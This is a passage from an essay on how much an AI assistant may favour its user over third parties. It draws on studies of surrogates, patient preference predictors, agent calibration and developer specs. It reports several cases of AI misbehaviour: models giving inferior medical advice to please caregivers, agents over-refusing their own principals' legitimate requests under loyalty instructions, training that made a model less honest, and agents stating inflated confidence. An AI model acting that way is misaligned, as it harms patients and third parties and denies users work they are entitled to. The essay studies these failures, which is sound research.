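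Even 68% may overstate how well relatives know a patient's wishes, because most people give the same answer to some of these questions. *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers: informed consent in hypothetical acute stroke scenarios* asked 200 patients whether they would want a clot-dissolving drug or no treatment after a stroke. Their surrogates predicted the answer correctly 96% of the time. But 195 of the patients wanted the drug, so predicting "yes" for everyone would have been right 97.5% of the time. The surrogates identified one of the five patients who would have refused.

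Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler (2007), in *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?*, tested a rule that used no information about the individual, not even age or sex. The rule predicted that a patient would want life-saving treatment if it offered at least a 1% chance of being able to reason, remember and communicate afterwards, and would otherwise refuse. The team based it on surveys of Americans and applied it to scenarios from the earlier studies. The rule was right 78.5% of the time and surrogates 78.4%. (Both figures exceed 68%, probably because these scenarios were easier than the ones the team left out.)

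*I Wish I Knew* (Meier, Wieczorek and colleagues, 2025) used a Swiss survey of people aged 50 and over to compare 667 people's beliefs about their partners' wishes with what the partners said. Almost everyone would forgo life-prolonging measures if they were incapacitated and unlikely to recover, yet many partners got this wrong or did not know.

| Decision | Relatives right | Same prediction for every patient right |
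|---|---|---|
| Life-saving treatment, various scenarios (Shalowitz and colleagues) | 78.4% | 78.5% |
| Clot-dissolving drug or no treatment after a stroke | 96% | 97.5% |
| Life-prolonging measures when recovery is unlikely (Meier and colleagues) | 81.3% | 94.6% |

The comparison in the last two rows is slightly unfair to relatives, because the uniform prediction is the answer that most of these same people gave. The rule in the first row came from other surveys, so that comparison avoids the problem.

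This is a difficulty for the epistemic defence, which requires an agent to know more about the person it favours than about whoever would lose out. On these questions, anyone with a copy of the rule could correctly predict a stranger's wishes about as often as a husband predicts his wife's. The stroke study also gives little sign that relatives are better at recognising unusual patients, where personal knowledge ought to help most. The surrogates missed four of the five patients who would have refused the drug and wrongly expected four others to refuse.

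Decisions about comas are an unusually hard test, since people seldom discuss them. A husband can probably predict his wife's choice of restaurant much better than a national survey could. But relatives do not seem to notice how much harder the medical questions are. Over 80% of the people in the Swiss survey felt that they knew their partner's wishes about medical treatment "rather" or "very" well, while on average they answered 1.9 of three treatment questions correctly. Those who felt they knew "very well" got about half a question more right than those who felt they did not know well. Like the language models tested earlier, partners were too confident overall, but their confidence still helped to show which answers were more likely to be right.

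### Predicting from other patients' answers

If a crude rule can predict patients' wishes as well as relatives can, a better rule might be more accurate than relatives. Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed building a *patient preference predictor* from a large survey. The survey would ask people what treatment they would want in various situations and record facts such as their age, gender and insurance status. An algorithm would then use the correlations to predict what a particular patient would want. For S, the output might be that most young women of her background would not want tube feeding to continue. Rid and Wendler intended the predictor mainly to help surrogates, though in some versions of the proposal it would replace part of the surrogates' role.

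*Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025), by Georg Starke and colleagues, presents the first such predictor based on machine learning. They used data on 1,811 Swiss people, from the same survey programme Meier and colleagues used, to predict whether each person would want resuscitation if their heart or breathing stopped. One model used only demographic facts, a clinical model used information a hospital would probably have on record, and a personalised model used richer information about what the person cared about. All three were more accurate than the participants' partners, and the best was 70.6% accurate.

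According to *When Algorithms Know Your End-Of-Life Wishes Better Than Loved Ones*, an episode of the medical podcast Code & Cure, partners predicted people's wishes correctly about 58% of the time, the demographic model a little over 60% and the personalised model just over 70%. The personalised model also used information on how important people thought it was not to be a burden or die alone, how often they prayed and how lonely they were. Yet facts such as age and sex influenced the predictions more than people's values or medical history did.

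The models' lead is less impressive than it looks. In Meier and colleagues' sample, 63.3% of people wanted resuscitation, so a program that predicted "yes" for everyone would have been right about 63% of the time. If the figure was similar in the larger sample, the demographic model had learned almost nothing about individuals, and the personalised model was about seven percentage points more accurate than predicting "yes" every time.

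The partners' 58% accuracy figure also seems to count "I don't know" as a wrong answer. Meier and colleagues found that 27.3% of partners gave a wrong answer about resuscitation. Together, the two figures suggest that about 15% of partners declined to guess and that those who guessed were right about 68% of the time, although the figures come from overlapping but different samples. The personalised model's lead over those who guessed would then be two or three points rather than twelve. A partner who admits to not knowing is also arguably doing better than a model that always answers, because doctors then know to look for other evidence.

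These scores weight both kinds of mistake equally, which few people would. If letting someone die who wanted resuscitation is three times as bad as reviving someone who did not, doctors should withhold resuscitation only when they are at least 75% confident that the patient would refuse it. A model could predict the wishes of 70.6% of patients correctly and still never give any patient a high enough probability of refusal to justify withholding it.

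Language models can also infer a patient's preferences from her answers to other questions. In *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?*, Cheng gave GPT-4 a sample of a person's choices between treatments and asked it to predict further choices. It predicted about 70% of them correctly. In an experiment that varied the sample size, accuracy rose from 53% with five examples to 64% with ten and then levelled off.

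*Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) reports that 20 examples of a person's decisions about which patient should receive a transplant produced little or no systematic improvement in language models' predictions of that person's other decisions. A small neural network trained on the same examples reached 82% accuracy when respondents had to choose a patient and 76% when they could also be undecided, so the examples contained plenty of information about the person that the language models failed to use.

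A team at the National University of Singapore is developing a system that asks people to work through medical scenarios while they are still well. According to NUS Medicine's *P4 (Personalised Patient Preference Predictor)*, the system learns how someone's priorities, such as living longer or staying independent, change with the circumstances, and shows which priorities lie behind each suggestion. An early prototype agreed with participants 86.7% of the time, but NUS Medicine does not give the number of participants or explain how it measured agreement. The method matters because a person who has seen a suggestion and its reasons may be persuaded by them, which would count as agreement but not as a correct prediction. Such persuasion may be acceptable when someone is planning ahead and the reasons are good.

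### Would a perfect predictor respect the patient?

Some critics object to predictors however accurate they are. Sharadin argued in 2018 that if courts are right to worry about holding a bus company liable merely because it runs most of the buses, then doctors should worry about removing a patient's feeding tube merely because most women like her would want it removed. Someone who thinks the courts are mistaken can dismiss both worries, but needs a reason to treat the two cases differently.

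There may be a reason to accept statistics in S's case but not in the bus case. The bus company can complain that a court is making it pay based on what is usually true, when the court could have left it alone. Doctors don't have that option with S, because continuing to feed her is as much a decision about her life as stopping. They also can't get better evidence by asking her. Courts accept statistics in some toxic substance cases where better evidence is unavailable, so a person could consistently accept them for S and reject them for the bus company.

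The philosopher Stephen John questioned whether a predictor would sort patients into categories suitable for deciding their treatment. Insurance status might predict what treatment people want, but an incapacitated patient would hardly have reasoned that she was insured and therefore wanted a feeding tube. Earp and colleagues summarise a strong version of his view, on which a decision on her behalf should take into account only the reasons, values and evidence that she considered or would have considered. Using a predictor could then give the right answer and still fail to respect her as someone who made her own decisions.

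Jardas, Wasserman and Wendler argue that such criticisms give no reason to reject predictors. One way to support their conclusion is to separate the reason for a treatment from the evidence about what the patient wanted. A doctor who checks the signature on a patient's written instructions relies on handwriting, which was not one of the patient's reasons for refusing a ventilator. The signature is evidence of what she decided, and her decision is the reason to follow the instructions. Similarly, insurance status could be evidence of what S wanted without being a reason for feeding her.

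John's supporters could answer that S's decision would have caused her signature but did not cause her insurance status. This is the causal test for individualised evidence again, and the two kinds of evidence do differ on it. But when the aim is to do what S wanted, that difference seems a poor reason to prefer a husband's hunch that is wrong a third of the time to a statistic that is wrong less often.

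Respecting S may involve more than that aim. Patients can have preferences about how others decide for them as well as about treatment, a point that Earp and colleagues credit to Mainz. One patient might want her husband to decide even if he is likely to misjudge her, while another might prefer statistics because she wants to spare him the decision. Refusing to use a predictor would override one of the second patient's wishes. Shalowitz and colleagues suggested letting people state in advance whether they would prefer a surrogate or a statistical prediction, which would settle the question for anyone who did so.

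Accuracy alone does not settle who should decide. The first patient may want her husband to choose because he is her husband, in which case his 68% accuracy is irrelevant. That fits the relationship reading of acquaintance, though she isn't asking him to put her ahead of anyone else.

Surrogates are open to predictors but want to keep control of the decisions. *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors* reports interviews with 26 people who had made decisions for someone else, and 21 of them supported using predictors. The other five would not use one because they had decided according to what was best for the patient, not what the patient would have chosen. Interviewees also worried that hospitals might use predictors to deny expensive care, or that predictors might be biased against minority groups.

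*Should artificial intelligence guide surrogate decisions in healthcare?* (BMJ, 2024) defends predictors differently. It grants that delivering the "right" treatment is not enough to respect autonomy, and justifies predictors by other benefits, such as honouring the patient's unique identity and easing the burden on surrogates. These benefits are real, but they do not show that the predictions amount to knowledge about S, because a husband could also take comfort from a wrong prediction.

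### A model of one patient

Earp and colleagues tried to answer the autonomy objections by changing the data. Their *personalised patient preference predictor* would be a language model fine-tuned on material by or about one patient, such as her emails, blog posts, medical records and answers to questions about treatment. Developers could train the model longer on the most relevant material. It would predict which treatment S would want, how she would want others to make the decision, and how certain and strong these preferences were. Even if most women like S would want the feeding to stop, the model might predict from her own writing that she would want it to continue.

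The proposal drew more than a dozen published responses. Two of the critics, Starke and Jox, argued that respecting a patient requires understanding her personal reasoning, and that this understanding comes from a rich shared history with her. (Starke later led the work on the Swiss predictor.) Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues reply in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* (2026) that whether a model can understand a patient's reasoning depends on what "understand" means. If it requires a conscious sense of how someone's reasons fit together, models are unlikely to have it, but not every preference comes from reasoning.

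They also concede that nobody can fully validate any method of predicting an incapacitated patient's wishes. There may be no record of what she wanted. She may die before anyone can ask her, or recover so changed by the illness that her answer no longer shows what she would have said before it. They recommend asking people who can still answer, including where possible some who are about to lose that ability, what they would want in imagined scenarios, then testing how well relatives and predictors guess their answers. Most of the accuracy figures in this debate therefore measure how well someone predicts what people say about an illness they do not yet have.

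Marchegiani (2026), in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, argues that personalising the predictor does not solve the problem. If the patient's records contain evidence that bears directly on the decision, the model is unnecessary. Suppose S once wrote to a friend that she would never want to live on a feeding tube. Her family and doctors could read the message themselves instead of having a model imitate her. The model would also make the evidence worse, because fine-tuning discards the date of the message, whom she was writing to and whether she was joking.

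Now suppose that S wrote nothing relevant. The model would still answer, probably in her style, but the content would come from patterns in what other people say. Marchegiani imagines a patient who often orders Chinese food and watches horror films. If people with those habits tended to refuse life support, the model might predict that this patient would too. It would then be doing what Rid and Wendler's predictor does, but with less reliable statistics. Its answer would not make this clear, so a grieving husband might easily mistake it for his wife's own view.

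Peng and colleagues' digital twins support the second half of this argument, since the twins' answers were closer to the model's answers without personal information than to the person's own. Someone reading a twin's answer could not have told how much of it came from the person.

The first half of Marchegiani's dilemma is less secure, because evidence can be relevant without settling the matter. S might have left hospital early after two operations, complained about how long doctors kept her grandfather alive, and given up a job she loved to live near the sea. None of these facts shows what she thought about feeding tubes, but together they might make one choice more likely. Relatives do not seem especially good at weighing such clues. *Prediction of life-story narrative for end-of-life surrogate's decision-making is inadequate* concluded that predicting these choices from a person's life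 story is inadequate. The dilemma cannot settle whether a model could combine the clues better than a relative, which has to be tested by experiment.

Her alternative is a *patient preference retriever*. It would search the patient's records for statements relevant to the decision and show them word for word, with their date, source and context, sorted by whether they support or count against a treatment. The family and doctors would then decide what the statements mean. If the retriever found nothing relevant, it could show that, whereas a fine-tuned model would produce a guess. The retriever could still mislead, for example by finding a gloomy message and missing a cheerful one, but a relative could read the message and object that S wrote it on an especially bad day.

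### What carries over to an assistant's user

The retriever would suit assistants well. Before booking the dermatologist's only opening, an assistant could show the user the sentence that led it to think she was in a hurry. She might explain that she had been worried about a meeting, not the rash. An assistant that could show only what similar users want would have good reason to doubt that it knew what she wanted.

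A user can also answer questions, which S cannot. In Marchegiani's second case, the records contain nothing relevant, so the hospital must choose between statistics and a relative's guess. An assistant that lacks relevant records can usually ask the user, so it rarely has the best excuse hospitals have for relying on group statistics.

The accuracy that justifies using a predictor in a hospital may not be enough to justify favouring someone. Doctors have to do something about S, so a predictor that is right 70.6% of the time is worth consulting if the alternative is a relative who is right 68% of the time. An assistant doesn't have to take the opening for its user. In the clinic example, it needs to be more than 75% confident that the user minds waiting, because another patient wants the same opening. Being slightly more accurate than her husband would not justify that much confidence.

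Relatives may decide for patients despite being wrong a third of the time, but this does not show that an assistant with similar accuracy may favour its user. Surrogates decide for someone without taking anything from anyone else. If S's husband misjudges her, S bears the consequences, whereas the man on the waiting list bears them if the assistant misjudges its user.

The autonomy objections also protect the patient, not a third party, from decisions based on what other people are like. An assistant's user could give up that protection by choosing a setting that lets it act on its best guess about her. She would then have little ground for complaint if it relied on a stereotype, but her consent would do nothing for the man who loses the appointment.

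In medicine, cases of favouring the user arise when the user is not the patient. *When Pleasing the User Compromises Care* (2026) tested models that played a doctor or vet advising a caregiver about someone else's treatment. The researchers kept the facts about each patient fixed and varied the caregiver's manner and preferred treatment. When caregivers asked for a clinically inferior option, models switched from appropriate to inappropriate advice substantially more often than after a neutral follow-up question. They also often went ahead without asking what the patient wanted. The caregivers had stated their preferences outright, so inferring those preferences more accurately would not have helped the patients.

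## How much favouring does an uncertain inference warrant?

When an assistant can neither dismiss an inference about its user nor treat it as settled, it has to decide how far to act on that inference. On the cautious position, the better the inference, the more it supports favouring the user. That support ends if the user contradicts the inference, new evidence undermines it, or someone else turns out to have a stronger claim.

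We can calculate this with the earlier formula for the value of help. The benefit is again 10, the loss is 5, and helping the stranger is worth 4.75. The last column of the table shows the most that asking the user could add, which is 10 minus the value of acting on the guess. This is because help is sure to match what she wants, and so is worth 10, if she knows what that is and says so.

| Chance that help matches the user's wants | Value of helping her | How many times greater the stranger's stakes must be to draw level | Most that asking her could add |
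|---|---|---|---|
| 65% | 4.75 | 1.00 | 5.25 |
| 75% | 6.25 | 1.32 | 3.75 |
| 85% | 7.75 | 1.63 | 2.25 |
| 95% | 9.25 | 1.95 | 0.75 |

The user's priority grows gradually with the assistant's confidence in its guess about what she wants. At 65%, the assistant knows her no better than the stranger and should treat them alike. Each percentage point above that adds 0.15 units to the value of helping her. Evidence against the guess reduces her priority just as gradually. If the assistant is 75% sure that she wants Thursday's opening and then finds a long meeting in her calendar that afternoon, its confidence might drop to 65%, which would leave her with no priority over the stranger.

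A third party's claim can outweigh the reason for favouring a user even if the guess about the user's preference is correct. The woman may really hate waiting, but the man on the waiting list may have a rash that is spreading towards his eyes. Even if his need is no greater than hers, he comes first if the assistant learns more about his wants than about hers.

What the user says normally replaces the guess, but it is most trustworthy when it goes against her own interest. There is little reason to doubt her if she says she can wait, but if she says she can't, she may be exaggerating a little to keep the appointment, and the man has no chance to reply.

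### What overconfidence does

Suppose the assistant believes its help has a 95% chance of matching what the user wants, when the true figure is 75%. It values helping her at 9.25 instead of 6.25, so it puts her first until the stranger's stakes are 1.95 times hers, although it should stop at 1.32 times. If his stakes are 1.8 times hers, helping him is worth 8.55. The assistant helps her anyway, thinking this does 0.7 units more good than helping him would, when it actually does 2.3 units less.

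The same mistake makes the assistant less likely to ask her, even though assistants that make it have the most to learn from asking. Asking her is worth up to 3.75, but the assistant estimates only 0.75. If the delay and annoyance of a question subtract 1 unit, a well-calibrated assistant asks and this one doesn't.

Overconfidence can also work against the user. If the assistant also overestimated its knowledge of the stranger by 20 percentage points, it would value helping him at 7.75, and she would come first only until his stakes were 1.19 times hers, which is less priority than she should get. Third parties lose out when an assistant is more overconfident about its user than about them, and there is some reason to expect this. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* cites a survey's observation that agents' stated confidence becomes more inflated as the memory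 in their context grows. An assistant may have months of memory about its user and only one line on a booking page about the stranger.

### When to ask, act or leave the opening alone

In the clinic example, the opening is worth 8 units to the man. It is worth 10 to the woman if she minds waiting and 2 if she doesn't. If the assistant asks her, it can give the opening to whoever gains more from it. When the assistant is 70% confident that she minds waiting, asking has an expected value of 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 8 = 9.4, compared with 8 for giving the man the opening without asking, so asking adds 1.4 units. At 75% confidence it adds 1.5, the maximum, and at 30% or 90% it adds only 0.6.

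A question is therefore most useful when the decision could go either way, not when the assistant is least sure. If the interruption counts as a loss of 1 unit, the assistant should ignore the opening below 50% confidence, ask between 50% and about 83%, and book without asking above that. An assistant that is right 70% of the time when it claims 90% confidence will book when it should ask.

The opening may disappear while the woman is deciding, but it isn't wasted if another patient takes it, and below 75% confidence the assistant would have left it for somebody else anyway. Delay matters more when the assistant has good grounds for high confidence. At a well-calibrated 90%, ignoring the inconvenience of interrupting her, asking is better than booking only if the opening has at least a two-thirds chance of still being there when she replies.

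The assistant can leave the opening alone and still help the woman by booking the date three weeks off and telling her about the earlier one.

Asking someone questions can also give them an advantage. In the first example, helping the woman is worth 10 once she has answered, and she comes first until the stranger's stakes are 2.11 times hers. This is fair if the assistant had no way of learning more about the stranger. If it could have messaged the clinic but didn't, part of her priority comes from its choice of whom to ask.

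### Agents that ask for clarification

In the clarification study cited above, Gregory Matsnev tested whether agents ask questions at the right times. He took a set of shopping and household tasks and removed details, such as the colour of a product or the object to put away, from half of them. An agent could ask for clarification, and it received the full instruction if the task was incomplete.

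Some agents reported only how confident they were in their next action. Others also rated how much the user had left unsaid, from 0 to 1, and had to ask the user a question if the rating was 0.5 or higher. A rating of 0.5 meant that the user probably had a specific preference and the agent would be guessing at it. The second rating helped because low confidence can mean either that the task is hard or that the request is vague, and only a vague request calls for a question. Across five models, adding this rating raised a score for asking at the right times by about 0.28 on a scale from 0 to 1.

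The models still differed widely. On the shopping tasks, GLM-4.7 asked questions about 83% of the incomplete requests and GPT-5.1 about 10%. Nearly three quarters of GPT-5.1's questions concerned requests that were already complete. Extra self-assessment also lowered average success from 28.6% to 27.0%, and from 32.1% to 19.2% on one demanding set of website tasks. In the failures that Matsnev inspected, agents often spent so much of their reasoning on whether the request was complete that they gave little thought to carrying it out.

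The agents' stated confidence was useful for ranking cases but too high to read as a probability, and the ratings of what users had left unsaid were no easier to interpret. When Matsnev raised the cut-off for asking from 0.5 to 0.75 on the household tasks, GPT-5.1 almost stopped asking and caught about 4% of the incomplete requests, while DeepSeek-v3.2 still caught 98%. A rating of 0.6 evidently means different things in different models.

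A ranking is enough for some purposes, such as choosing the 20 least certain of 100 bookings for an assistant to ask about. But favouring one person over another requires comparing the guess with a threshold, such as 75% in the clinic, and a ranking doesn't show where that threshold falls. All 100 guesses might be below it. To find out whether any are above it, the developer has to check the assistant's stated confidence against a record of right and wrong guesses.

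Matsnev suspects that agents are overconfident partly because they rate an action after choosing it, when they tend to justify it instead of criticising it. As a simple precaution, a booking assistant could look for openings only after estimating how much its user minds waiting, so that an attractive slot doesn't influence the estimate.

### Letting users edit the inference

Another way to correct a guess is to show it to the user in plain words. Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026), in *From Weights to Words*, tried this with 450 people who judged moral dilemmas and 449 who chose between films. Each person made 20 choices between two options. Two films differ in many ways, and the chooser may have cared about only one of those differences, so the researchers had a language model identify ten qualities that might matter, such as a film's emotional depth or the intensity of its action.

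One group saw only the options. The others also saw three inferences about what they liked after each choice. Some could keep or remove each inference, while others could adjust it on a five-step scale from wanting to skip that quality to loving it. Wojtowicz and colleagues then compared predictions of choices the model had not yet been given, with and without the participants' edits.

| Type of edit | Change in accuracy, moral dilemmas | Change in accuracy, films |
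|---|---|---|
| Keep or remove | +4.5 points | −0.7 points (no reliable effect) |
| Move along a scale | +2.3 points | +2.6 points |

The edits helped most when the model had data on only a few choices, and their advantage shrank as the data grew. An assistant often has similarly little data. For example, a woman who has never needed a dermatologist has left no record of how she feels about waiting for one.

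Participants preferred the edited profiles in all four tests, including one where editing didn't improve the predictions. The comparison is rough, because the profiles they judged were made with different settings from those used to measure accuracy. Still, it gives developers a reason not to treat a user's approval of her profile as proof that it is accurate.

Nobody in these experiments could gain at another person's expense. If a profile helped decide who got scarce appointments, a user who was happy to wait would have a reason to leave "hates waiting" in it. The man on the waiting list could not edit what her assistant had inferred about him. One remedy would be to immediately apply any edit that weakens the user's claim, and to treat any edit that strengthens it as further evidence but not as conclusive. For tailoring, where nobody else loses, the assistant could accept both kinds of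 edit.

### What developers ask of their models

Developers want models to act on unstated wants to some extent. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes how the company wants its models to behave, asks Claude to attend to "background desiderata", preferences that a user might not mention even if asked about her goals, such as wanting to keep the programming language she is already using. Claude should look for the most plausible interpretation of a request without making "too many of its own assumptions about what the user 'really' wants", and should ask if the request is genuinely ambiguous. It should also avoid unfounded assumptions about a user's age based on indirect or inconclusive information, which would rule out one kind of stereotyping.

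Anthropic distinguishes Claude's principals, the people Claude acts for, from other people whose interests Claude should give weight to. In a negotiation, Claude should be honest and considerate towards the other side without representing its interests. The clinic patient is more distant still, because he appears only in a notice on a web page. Under Anthropic's rules, Claude should treat instructions in such material as information, not commands, so it must consider the man's notice but need not do what it asks. This fits the cautious position, although the passage doesn't specify how much weight his interests should get or how sure Claude must be before a guess about its user justifies disadvantaging him.

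In an earlier version of its Model Spec, OpenAI (2025) asked the assistant to consider which actions are sensitive to assumptions about the user's intent and to ask clarifying questions as appropriate. Its example was a user who asks for help cleaning up their desktop and loses all their files. Sensitivity is a good test of whether to ask. Booking the dermatologist is sensitive to the guess that the woman minds waiting, because the assistant should leave the opening alone if she doesn't. The assistant would search for dermatologists either way.

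OpenAI revised its Model Spec in October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models which take more consequential actions need to understand people's intentions and values, so that they can use judgement when their instructions don't cover a situation. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), a new subsection covers how conversations and memories should inform a model's view of what people want. Care, one of the five values, includes attending to the circumstances of people affected by the model's work.

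Inference and the interests of the people it might harm thus both have a larger official role than before, and the difficult cases are those where they conflict. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, found the new version similar to the old one in philosophy and practice, and complained that many of its new examples have answers that are obvious for several reasons. Such examples do little to teach a model what to do in a difficult case, such as whether to make a booking that disadvantages a stranger on a 70% guess that the user would want it.

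### Loyalty to a principal who has given a brief

PrincipalBench, Li and Shi's test of agents that deal with another party on someone's behalf, shows how hard it is to train loyalty without side effects. Its 75 scenarios cover several ways of failing a principal, including revealing her secrets, giving in to pressure and refusing her reasonable requests. Some also test whether the agent protects third parties. For example, an agent acting for a witness fails if it names other witnesses when asked "Who else saw the incident?", even if it keeps everything about its principal private.

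Li and Shi wrote instructions to make agents more loyal. One told the agent to regard the other party as a stranger whose credentials and claims of urgency are negotiating tactics. With the instructions, Qwen3-32B's failures fell from 25% to 12%, but GPT-5-mini's rose from 44% to 76% because it already refused too much and began refusing even more. The instructions also made an agent refuse its own principal's requests in nine of a separate set of 12 conversations. Labelling each message with its sender cut this to three. None of the methods they tried produced an agent that both kept secrets well and rarely refused legitimate requests.

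Li and Shi report that Anthropic had a related problem. It trained Claude Opus 4.7 in business skills and in resisting adversarial agents, and found that this training contributed to dishonesty. Anthropic removed the training for Opus 4.8, which was more honest but also easier to scam and worse at negotiating.

An agent that treats every stranger's urgency as a tactic will never recognise a stronger claim than its user's, so it cannot give way to one. Such suspicion makes sense in a car sale, where a buyer who says he has two other cars to see that afternoon may well be bluffing, but it makes much less sense when booking a clinic appointment. Another patient who asks for an earlier date may exaggerate too, but the assistant should discount his claim only about as much as it would discount the same claim from its own user. Developers who train assistants to negotiate therefore need to check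 that the assistants don't carry the same suspicion into bookings.

### Does the role settle the matter?

The cautious position holds that how much an assistant should favour its user depends on how well it has inferred the user's preferences. A rival view bases favouring on the assistant's role, much as Goodin based a lifeguard's duty on being appointed to the job. On this view, poor inference limits how an assistant can serve its user, but the assistant should still do so.

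Current thinking about AI gives the role view some support. Anthropic decides whether someone counts as a user by their role in the conversation. Genasci Smith, Wu and King (2026), in *Designing Loyalty*, a Stanford University policy brief, want the law to impose a duty of loyalty, like that of doctors and lawyers, on the companies that develop and deploy AI agents. The duty would fall on the companies because software has no legal personhood and no assets to pay damages. The companies would have to act in users' best interests within the scope of the task a user had delegated.

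The role view is right about most of what an assistant does. An assistant should search thoroughly, compare clinics and fill in forms for its user however little it knows about her. But the distinction between how and whether doesn't hold when serving her means taking something from someone else. If she doesn't mind waiting, an assistant that takes Thursday's opening helps her very little and hurts the man much more.

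A defender could reply that the assistant's role gives her interests extra weight. If they count one and a half times as much as his, the assistant needs to be only 42% sure that she minds waiting, and if they count twice as much, only 25%. The inference becomes irrelevant only if her interests count more than four times as much as his, which would be an extraordinary degree of partiality.

The proposed legal duty doesn't supply that weight. Genasci Smith and colleagues worry about companies that profit at their users' expense, for example through a travel agent that books an expensive affiliated hotel without mentioning cheaper, better-reviewed ones. They would require companies to disclose commercial ties, avoid steering users towards the company's own products when that harms the users, use the data they collect only to carry out instructions unless the user consents to more, and get consent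 before certain high-stakes actions. A draft bill in the US Senate also targets agents that benefit their provider at the user's expense. These rules settle conflicts between the user and the company, but the man on the waiting list is a third party.

A company that wanted to push an affiliated hotel could claim that its agent had inferred that the user likes comfort, and the user would find this hard to disprove. Requiring agents to show the evidence for such inferences would protect users as well as strangers.

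The best argument for the role view is that the woman could have booked the opening herself. Clinics usually give appointments to whoever books first, and few people would blame her for not checking who else was waiting. An assistant that books for her seems to do only what she was entitled to do.

But she can choose whether to use that entitlement. Some people who saw the man's notice would let him have the earlier date, and others would take it without hesitation. An assistant that books on a guess uses her entitlement without knowing whether she would have used it. The assistant's role here supports asking her. It can tell her that another patient is hoping for the opening and ask whether she still wants it. If she says yes, the assistant acts on her decision, and whether she ought to have been more generous is a question about her conduct.

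### Should a guess ever count against a third party?

Sceptics draw the opposite conclusion and want a flat rule that an assistant may never disadvantage anyone else because of a guess about a user. The man bears the risk of an error he cannot see and never agreed to. A flat rule would also be simple to audit. Most importantly, overconfidence could not distort it, because it wouldn't depend on any figure the assistant reports about itself.

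The rule does little harm when the assistant can ask, since it can still book the opening once the woman has said she wants it. It does more harm when she can't be reached. Suppose an airline cancels a woman's evening flight while she is asleep, and one seat remains on the first flight in the morning. Her calendar shows that she has to testify in court at noon. She has never said she wants that seat, so under the flat rule her assistant must leave it, perhaps for a passenger who only wants to get home before lunch. Most people would think the assistant had let her down badly, and the other passenger would have little reason to complain if it had taken the seat.

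The rule is also hard to apply evenly. The assistant's view that the man wants Thursday's opening is itself an inference, drawn from a notice that may be a week old. A rule that lets guesses about him count against her, but never the reverse, is not impartial. The line between a guess and an instruction is also unclear. A user who writes "get me in as soon as you can" has been fairly explicit, but she may have meant as soon as is convenient.

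A narrower rule, which is much easier to defend, would bar an assistant from acting on a guess about the user's preferences at someone else's expense if it could easily ask the user first, if the guess rests only on what similar people want, or if the other person could suffer serious and irreversible harm. Contrary to moral encroachment, the stakes would limit only what the assistant may do with its guess, not how confident it should be.

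Even the flat rule may be a sensible temporary default for a developer with no record of how often its assistant's guesses are right, because the developer cannot yet tell whether guesses made with 90% confidence are right about 90% of the time. As it gathers records, it could relax the rule one type of guess at a time, wherever the guesses prove as accurate as the assistant's confidence implied, perhaps starting with travel plans that appear in a user's calendar.
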